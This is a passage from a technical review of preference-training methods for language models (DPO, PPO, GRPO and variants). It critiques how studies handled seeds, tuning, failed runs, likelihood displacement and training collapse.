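In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) compared how well the methods reduce social bias. They trained Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, on about 21,000 prompts. For DPO they used the IPO variant. PPO and GRPO used the same prompts and a small reward model.

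| Test | Starting model | DPO (IPO) | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of open-ended text about social groups (lower is better) | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Toxicity on prompts likely to provoke it (lower is better) | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous questions (higher is better) | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

DPO reduced toxicity more than PPO did, while PPO was better at avoiding stereotypes. GRPO did best on all three tests, but it generated four answers per prompt. With two, its toxicity scores were 0.0243 and 0.0242, both slightly worse than DPO's.

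All three methods trained for three epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Using the same rate doesn't make the comparison fair, because a rate that works well for one method can be far too low for another. When the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2, DPO and PPO barely changed the model, and toxicity on the first test fell only from 0.0169 to 0.0168 with both. This suggests that the learning rate was too low for them or that the data didn't suit this model.

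The paper presents PPO as unstable because the standard deviation of its reward during training averaged 0.143, compared with 0.067 for GRPO. These figures describe how much rewards varied within one run of each method, so they don't measure variance between runs. They may not be comparable, depending on how the software calculates them. Four answers to the same prompt will usually get more similar scores than answers to different prompts, so GRPO could have a lower standard deviation even if it trained no more steadily than PPO.

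Reddy and colleagues also tested whether GRPO's advantages were statistically significant. Those tests covered only variation between test prompts, so a second training run of each method could still have changed the ranking of DPO and PPO.

### Whether the comparisons were fair

None of these studies lists the final accuracy of every PPO and DPO run, including the collapsed ones. *Leftover Lunch* comes closest, with three runs of each method, but it reports average rewards from the best checkpoints. Huang and colleagues ran each method with four seeds and published their failed PPO runs, but their DPO figures are ranking accuracies, not win rates.

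| Study | Runs behind each quality score | Tuning | Treatment of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | One | Learning rate ten times as high for PPO | No failure count |
| Baheti and colleagues | Three | Four learning rates for PPO, one shared by the offline methods | Best checkpoint of each run |
| Ivison and colleagues | One per dataset | Search for both methods | Collapses in pilot runs mentioned but not counted |
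| Tanna and Jindal | One for DPO | Four configurations for PPO, one for DPO | All four PPO failures reported |
| Reddy and colleagues | One | Same learning rate for all methods | No failure count |

Three runs per method are still few. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on a simulated robot control task, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (*p* = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to make such a split, and others would have given smaller differences. But if the two groups had been labelled as different methods, a researcher could easily have reported that one was better.

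Equal tuning is harder to define than an equal number of runs. Trying more settings raises the best score even when no setting is better than the others. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of four is on average 1.03 points above the mean, and the best of nine is 1.49 points above it. The difference of about 0.46 points is two-thirds of PPO's advantage in Ivison and colleagues' study. Testing the chosen settings on new data removes this bias. Their study partly did this with the three datasets they hadn't used for tuning, and PPO scored higher there too.

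Tuning on a single seed can also mislead researchers when a method sometimes collapses. They may choose a setting that fails in a quarter of runs, because a single run will look fine three times out of four. They may also reject a good setting because its only run happened to fail. Both errors are more likely with PPO than with a method that rarely collapses.

None of the studies compares PPO and DPO using the same computing time. In Ivison and colleagues' study, PPO took about three days on UltraFeedback, plus ten hours to train the reward model, while DPO took nine hours. If the hardware was the same, a developer could have trained nine DPO models in the time PPO needed for one, and used those runs to try more settings or keep the best of several seeds.

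Leaving out failed runs matters most when the difference between the methods is small. Suppose a healthy PPO run scores $\Delta$ points higher than DPO, a collapsed run scores $L$ points lower than a healthy one, and DPO never collapses. The two methods then have the same average when PPO's collapse rate is

$$p = \frac{\Delta}{L}$$

The Llama 3 model trained with extra prompts scored 6.9 points lower than the one trained without them. If each collapse lowered the score by that much, a collapse rate of about 10% would cancel PPO's average advantage of 0.7 points. If each collapse lowered it by 20 points, a rate of 3.5% would be enough. To rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, researchers would need 29 PPO runs in a row without a collapse.

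## Spread and failure in offline preference training

Offline runs take little compute, so researchers can repeat them far more often than PPO runs. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters in about 240 runs. One DPO run on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on a single GPU. Li's software supports 51 training methods, including PPO, but the main results table omits PPO. The best online method at 1.5 billion parameters was SGRPO, a GRPO variant that sampled four answers per problem and used no KL penalty.

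Li built preference pairs from the models' own answers to 7,473 GSM8K training problems and tested each model on 1,319 others. The comparison includes DPO and three related losses. IPO targets a fixed gap between the two answers' log-ratios instead of an ever larger one. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad. SimPO drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token.

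The table gives accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which solved 31.2% of the problems before training. The last column comes from earlier runs that had a seed-handling bug.

| Method | Three runs | Mean and reported standard deviation | Score with every seed before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO (online) | 57.5, 57.9, 58.6 | 58.0 ± 0.6 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.9, 55.2, 54.0 | 54.4 ± 0.6 | 54.7 |
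| IPO | 52.5, 52.2, 52.0 | 52.2 ± 0.2 | 52.4 |
| KTO | 51.3, 53.2, 48.9 | 51.2 ± 1.8 | 51.7 |
| DPO | 49.6, 49.4, 48.2 | 49.1 ± 0.6 | 51.2 |
| SimPO | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 | 38.7 ± 1.8 | 43.4 |

All 12 preference runs beat the starting model. If each run had the same chance of failing to do so, that chance was below about 22% with 95% confidence.

### A seed that changed nothing

In distributed training, PyTorch's DistributedSampler determines the order of the examples. It has its own seed, which is 0 unless the program sets it, and Li's program never passed it the run's seed. Every offline run therefore trained on the same examples in the same order. The runs also started from the same weights, and the arithmetic was repeatable, so different seeds produced identical models. DPO scored exactly 51.18% with seeds 42, 123 and 456.

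This bug can make offline methods look more stable than online ones, because online runs also sample answers, which can differ even if the prompts arrive in a fixed order. A study with the bug might report a standard deviation of 0.0 for DPO and 0.6 for SGRPO because its three DPO runs were identical.

After the fix, the reported spread is 0.61 points for DPO and 0.57 for SGRPO, but the two were calculated differently. The individual scores show that Li divided the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs for the offline methods, but by one less than that for SGRPO. With SGRPO's formula, the usual one for a small sample, DPO's spread is 0.75. If both methods had the same true spread, two groups of three runs would differ at least this much about 74% of the time, so these runs are no evidence that DPO is more repeatable than SGRPO.

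The bug also hid an error in the averages. All five offline methods scored higher before the fix than they did on average afterwards. DPO's original 51.18% was higher than any of its three corrected scores, and SimPO's original score was 4.8 points above its corrected mean. The original data order may have happened to raise the scores, and more runs with the bug would not have revealed this because they would have used the same order.

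Li retrained the offline models at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, but several zeros remain in the results for the models with 0.5 and 7 billion. These zeros affect one of the study's main findings, that SimPO goes from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion. At 7 billion, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO scored 83.9%, but each score amounts to a single run.

At 3 billion parameters, DPO averaged 14.4 ± 2.0% over two runs, which scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li suggests that stability may depend on model size, but two runs are too few to establish this. The usual formula, which divides by n − 1, gives a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1.3 to 91 points. The 16.45% score is identical to the one from before the fix, so that run may have been carried over.

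These scores are low mainly because the 3-billion-parameter model seldom used the required answer format. Before training, it scored 10.7% under strict marking and 62.9% when a lenient program searched its text for the answer. In the runs before the fix, DPO raised the strict score to 16.5% but lowered the lenient score to 42.9%. Supervised fine-tuning and SimPO lowered the lenient score to 44.3% and 40.6%. The spread of the strict scores does not show this drop of about 20 points under all three methods. The models had not necessarily become worse at mathematics, because the lenient program may have picked out the wrong numbers.

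### Twenty versions of the DPO loss

Li also trained 20 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters with five seeds each. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. The best variant, ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term, averaged 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%.

The paper states that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of 1 point. That can't be right for DPO, whose standard deviation in this experiment was 2.27 points. By the sample-size rule for two methods with equal spread, detecting a 1-point difference would take about 81 runs per method. Five runs per method can reliably detect a difference of about 4 points, or 5.5 under the stricter threshold that Li used. The experiment therefore rules out large improvements over DPO, but not smaller ones that would still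 be useful.

The variants' standard deviations ranged from 0.60 points for ORPO to 5.13 for AlphaPO, although both are offline methods that need no reference model. The loss of a variant called SPPO diverged to 84, but its models still averaged 52.6%, so a diverging loss does not necessarily ruin the result.

The source of much of this spread is unclear. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 variants ended with byte-identical losses for all five seeds, which Li attributes to the same sampler bug. Yet every variant shows a spread in accuracy, even though identical models that always choose their most likely next token should give nearly identical answers. Li doesn't explain this. Small numerical differences during testing might account for some of the spread, or the losses and accuracies might come from different sets of runs.

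The 2.27 points for DPO are therefore a doubtful estimate of how much its results vary between seeds. This figure is three times the 0.75 from the corrected runs, although groups of five and three runs with the same true spread would differ this much about 20% of the time.

### Rounding noise as large as the effect of the seed

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) tested DPO's repeatability by training LoRA adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, with the data shuffled according to each seed. Across five seeds, DPO improved the average score on four benchmarks by 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Five more runs with the seed fixed at 42 had a standard deviation of 0.4.

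Rounding differences between runs on several GPUs thus produced about as much variation as a change of seed. In Li's runs, by contrast, a fixed data order gave identical models. Fixing the seed may not reproduce a DPO model exactly, but in this setup the differences were small whether or not the seed was fixed.

Reward models varied more. Their average score on a ranking benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across five seeds and 0.4 points with the seed fixed. On the part of the benchmark that tests near-ties, the standard deviations were 7.2 and 0.8 points. This variation can carry over to PPO when each run trains a new reward model.

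DPO's small spread may also reflect how little it changed the model, since a method that left the model untouched would have almost no spread. IPO and SimPO improved the average by 10.6 and 9.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.5. The standard deviation was about 9% of the improvement for DPO, 10% for IPO and 16% for SimPO.

An average can also hide differences between runs. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, compared two seeds each of SimPO and KTO on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall, while the KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%. On problems with four events, the two KTO runs scored 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 questions out of 200. On problems with six events, both scored 14.5%.

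*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) studied political preferences using three seeds and found that DPO generally made models less sensitive to the seed. DPO's effect on a later GRPO stage depended on the model and the measure, so a stable DPO stage doesn't guarantee that the whole pipeline will be stable.

### How the preferred answer can become less likely

In a characteristic failure of DPO, the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities. Since probabilities add up to 1, other answers must gain the probability these two lose. A small spread between runs would not reveal this failure.

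*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and explains where the probability goes. A language model represents the text so far as a vector. It scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of this vector and the token's vector, then turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. This raises the probability of any token whose vector points in a similar direction.

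Suppose a model can answer only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the training data prefers "No" to "Never". With the vectors in the table, DPO moves the text's vector in the direction (2, 1) − (3, 0) = (−1, 1). For simplicity, only the text's vector moves, and it takes one full step.

| Answer | Token vector | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | 85% | −1 | 24% |
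| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | 10% | −3 | 0.4% |
| Yes (absent from the data) | (−2, 1) | 5% | +3 | 76% |

The model now usually answers "Yes", even though it favors "No" over "Never" by 63 to 1 instead of 8.5 to 1. Training still appears to be working because the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the first coordinate measures how negative a word is, "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the model toward "Yes".

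Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. Displacement can also be harmless, as when they trained Llama 3 to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to other spellings, such as "yes".

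The effect isn't limited to training examples. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both preferred and rejected answers also became much less likely on test data.

### Refusal training that produced fewer refusals

Displacement did more damage when Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request. A judge model identified refusals, which were preferred over other answers, and a reward model broke ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so DPO often lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another.

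After training, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Gemma 2B's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and both models showed similar drops on test requests. Refusals dropped even though nothing in the preference pairs taught the models to be helpful at the expense of refusing.

The team traced the problem to pairs that the model represents in similar ways. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same for the rejected one. Their similarity score is

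$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

where the first term multiplies the two vectors together and the second is the squared length of $H^+$. If both vectors point the same way but the rejected answer's is 1.5 times as long, the score is $0.5\,\|H^+\|^2$. If it is half as long, the score is $-0.5\,\|H^+\|^2$. Pairs with high scores therefore often had a longer rejected answer.

To test the score, the researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, each group with a different level of similarity, using three runs per group. The preferred answers lost more probability as similarity increased, and gained probability in the groups with the lowest similarity. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

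### Does DPO push harder on rejected answers?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, offer another account of the falling probabilities. Let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected answers. The gradients of the DPO loss have the ratio

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^-}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-}$$

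In DPO, if the preferred answer has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient for the rejected answer is 100 times as large. Yan and colleagues argue that DPO therefore ends up suppressing rejected answers and stops guiding the model toward preferred ones. The probability of the preferred answers then falls too, because they share words and patterns with the rejected ones.

Their small simulation, with four prompts and ten possible answers, behaves this way. Two of the answers never appear in the preference data. Preferred answers gained probability at first but later lost some of it, while the two unseen answers became more likely.

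However, the imbalance appears only when the gradient is taken with respect to probabilities. DPO's loss compares log-probabilities, and the two gradients with respect to those are equal and opposite. The same is true of an ordinary reward model's gradients with respect to its two scores, although Yan and colleagues present this balance as an advantage of reward models. The shared words and patterns are the more important part of their explanation, and they fit Razin and colleagues' account. A more basic difference is that a reward model can lower one answer's score without raising any other, whereas a policy that lowers one answer's probability must raise the probability of others, because its probabilities add up to 1.

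Yan and colleagues also tested whether it matters who wrote the answers. They trained two Baichuan 2 models on mathematics problems, and GPT-4 marked the results. The table shows the percentage of answers with full marks.

| Training | 13 billion parameters | 33 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| Model wrote both answers | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Model wrote only the rejected answer | 32.9 | 44.2 |
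| Model wrote only the preferred answer | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Model wrote neither | 26.8 | 46.6 |

DPO worked best for both models when each had written both answers in its training pairs. When both answers came from outside data, DPO lowered the smaller model's result by 5.4 points compared with no DPO but raised the larger model's by 2.1. The theory doesn't explain this reversal, and each figure appears to come from one training run. The refusal experiment also shows that using answers written by the model itself doesn't prevent displacement if the two answers are too similar.

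### A ranking gap with every seed

A model trained with DPO can also rank answers less accurately than a reward model trained on the same preference data. In the summarization study, Huang and colleagues found this gap at every model size and with every seed, although they used the same learning rate and order of examples for both. If each of the 12 comparisons between the two had been a coin toss, the reward model would have been more accurate in all of them about once in 4,000 times.

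The researchers suspect three causes. A reward model's loss applies only to the score at the end of an answer, while DPO's involves every token. DPO's loss also contains $\beta$, which they set to 0.05 to match their PPO runs. Finally, a reward model can produce large score differences through its last layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

The last two causes reinforce each other. To separate two answers by one point of implicit reward at $\beta = 0.05$, DPO has to change the difference between their log-ratios by 20. Typical summaries in this dataset had 32 and 30 tokens, so the log-probability of each preferred token would have to rise by about 0.32 and that of each rejected token would have to fall by the same amount. This would raise the probability of each preferred token by 38% and lower that of each rejected token by 28%. A different $\beta$ or learning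 rate might have narrowed the gap.

Yan and colleagues saw a similar difference with a 33-billion-parameter model. DPO's ranking accuracy fluctuated during training, while the reward model's was much steadier. Such fluctuations make the result depend more on when training stops.

### Collapse on a fixed set of programs

Offline training can also collapse. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) trained six coding models with RLOO. They used 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted for 609 programming problems, instead of sampling new programs. Correct programs earned a reward of 1, programs that failed their tests earned −0.1, and programs that didn't compile earned −1.

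The table shows the percentage of problems in MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, that each model solved on its first attempt.

| Model | Learning rate | Before training | Best epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 48 (epoch 4) | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 13 | 54 (epoch 2) | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 79 (epoch 1) | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 56 | 57 (epoch 5) | 57 |
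| DeepSeek 6.7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 34 (epoch 4) | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 9 (epoch 1) | 0 |

Scores depended heavily on the learning rate. At 2 × 10⁻⁶, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model never scored above 14%. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it scored 14%, 54%, 26% and 14% in the first four epochs and 0% from the fifth onward. Stopping one epoch before or after the peak would have given less than half of the best score.

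Anand and colleagues connect the collapses to the variance of the log-probabilities a model gives to tokens in the training programs. At learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or below, this variance ended below 0.12. In two runs that collapsed to 0%, it reached 3,224 and 4,095. At a variance of 3,224, one standard deviation is about 57, or a factor of more than 10²⁴ in probability.

The variance also rose in runs that improved before they collapsed, and runs in which it stayed low learned little, so a rise alone isn't a clear warning. The rise may also be partly a result of the collapse, since a broken model would probably give very low probabilities to ordinary code. The researchers suggest using the variance to decide when to stop training, together with the gap between the model's highest token score and the score of the token in the data. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this gap grew faster for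 incorrect programs than for correct ones as training approached collapse.

Incorrect programs are a particular problem for this kind of offline training. For a program with an advantage of −1, the loss is its log-probability, which has no lower bound, and the program is penalized again in every epoch, however unlikely it has become. Sampling can disturb online training, but it can also stabilize it, because the policy rarely generates an answer that has become very unlikely, so the penalties for that answer soon stop.

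DPO has some protection against this, because the weight on a pair's gradient shrinks as the gap between the answers grows. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a log-ratio gap of 50, the weight is about 1.3% of its initial value. The collapses in these coding models show that training can collapse without sampling, a learned reward model or a value model, but because of this protection they don't show how often DPO would fail.

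The study doesn't report repeated seeds, but an appendix gives a best score of 42% for the smallest Qwen model with the same learning rate and the original data, compared with 48% in the main experiment. If both runs used the same recipe, their best checkpoints differed by 6 points.

### Similar runs can share an error

Training on fixed data removes one reason for runs to differ, the random sampling of answers during training. The small spread in *ActiveUltraFeedback* and the nearly identical DPO weights that Liang and colleagues found fit this argument. Li's corrected runs don't fit it, because DPO varied about as much as an online method, and KTO and SimPO appeared to vary more.

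But the same data also gives every run the same blind spots. Suppose a method's runs fall short of the best achievable score by $b$ points on average, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The average squared shortfall is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2$$

A method that falls 5 points short on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has an average squared shortfall of 25.25. For a method that falls 1 point short on average, with a standard deviation of 3, the figure is 10. The first method has a much smaller spread but worse results. Running more seeds would improve the estimate of its average but wouldn't show that all its runs share an error.

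Displacement is likely to be such an error, because it depends on the pairs and on how the starting model represents them, and neither changes with the seed. If no pair in the data compares "No" with "Yes", every DPO run lacks a direct signal against "Yes". If a PPO policy began to answer "Yes", a good reward model would give that answer a low score, and training would make it less likely again. But a reward model trained on the same comparisons might also score "Yes" too highly, and PPO would then reinforce the mistake, as it did with the summaries without spaces.

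Preference training can worsen a flaw that its scoring doesn't penalize, even when each round uses new answers. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used repeated rounds of DPO, with new candidate answers in each round, to train models to turn another model's internal vectors into text. Their reward measured the information in the text and did not directly penalize repetition. For Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds raised the average score for recovered information from 0.458 to 0.608, but the share of highly repetitive outputs also rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. Repetition increased in all six combinations of models they tested.

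Researchers would have to change the data as well as the seed between runs to find errors that come from the data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* partly did this by selecting new preference pairs from a fixed pool of scored answers for each of five seeds. The standard deviation of the average score was 0.6 points, twice that with fixed pairs. The selected pairs also produced about three times the improvement, so the spread was smaller relative to the improvement. All five selections used the same pool and the same judge, so an error in the judge's scores could still have affected every run.
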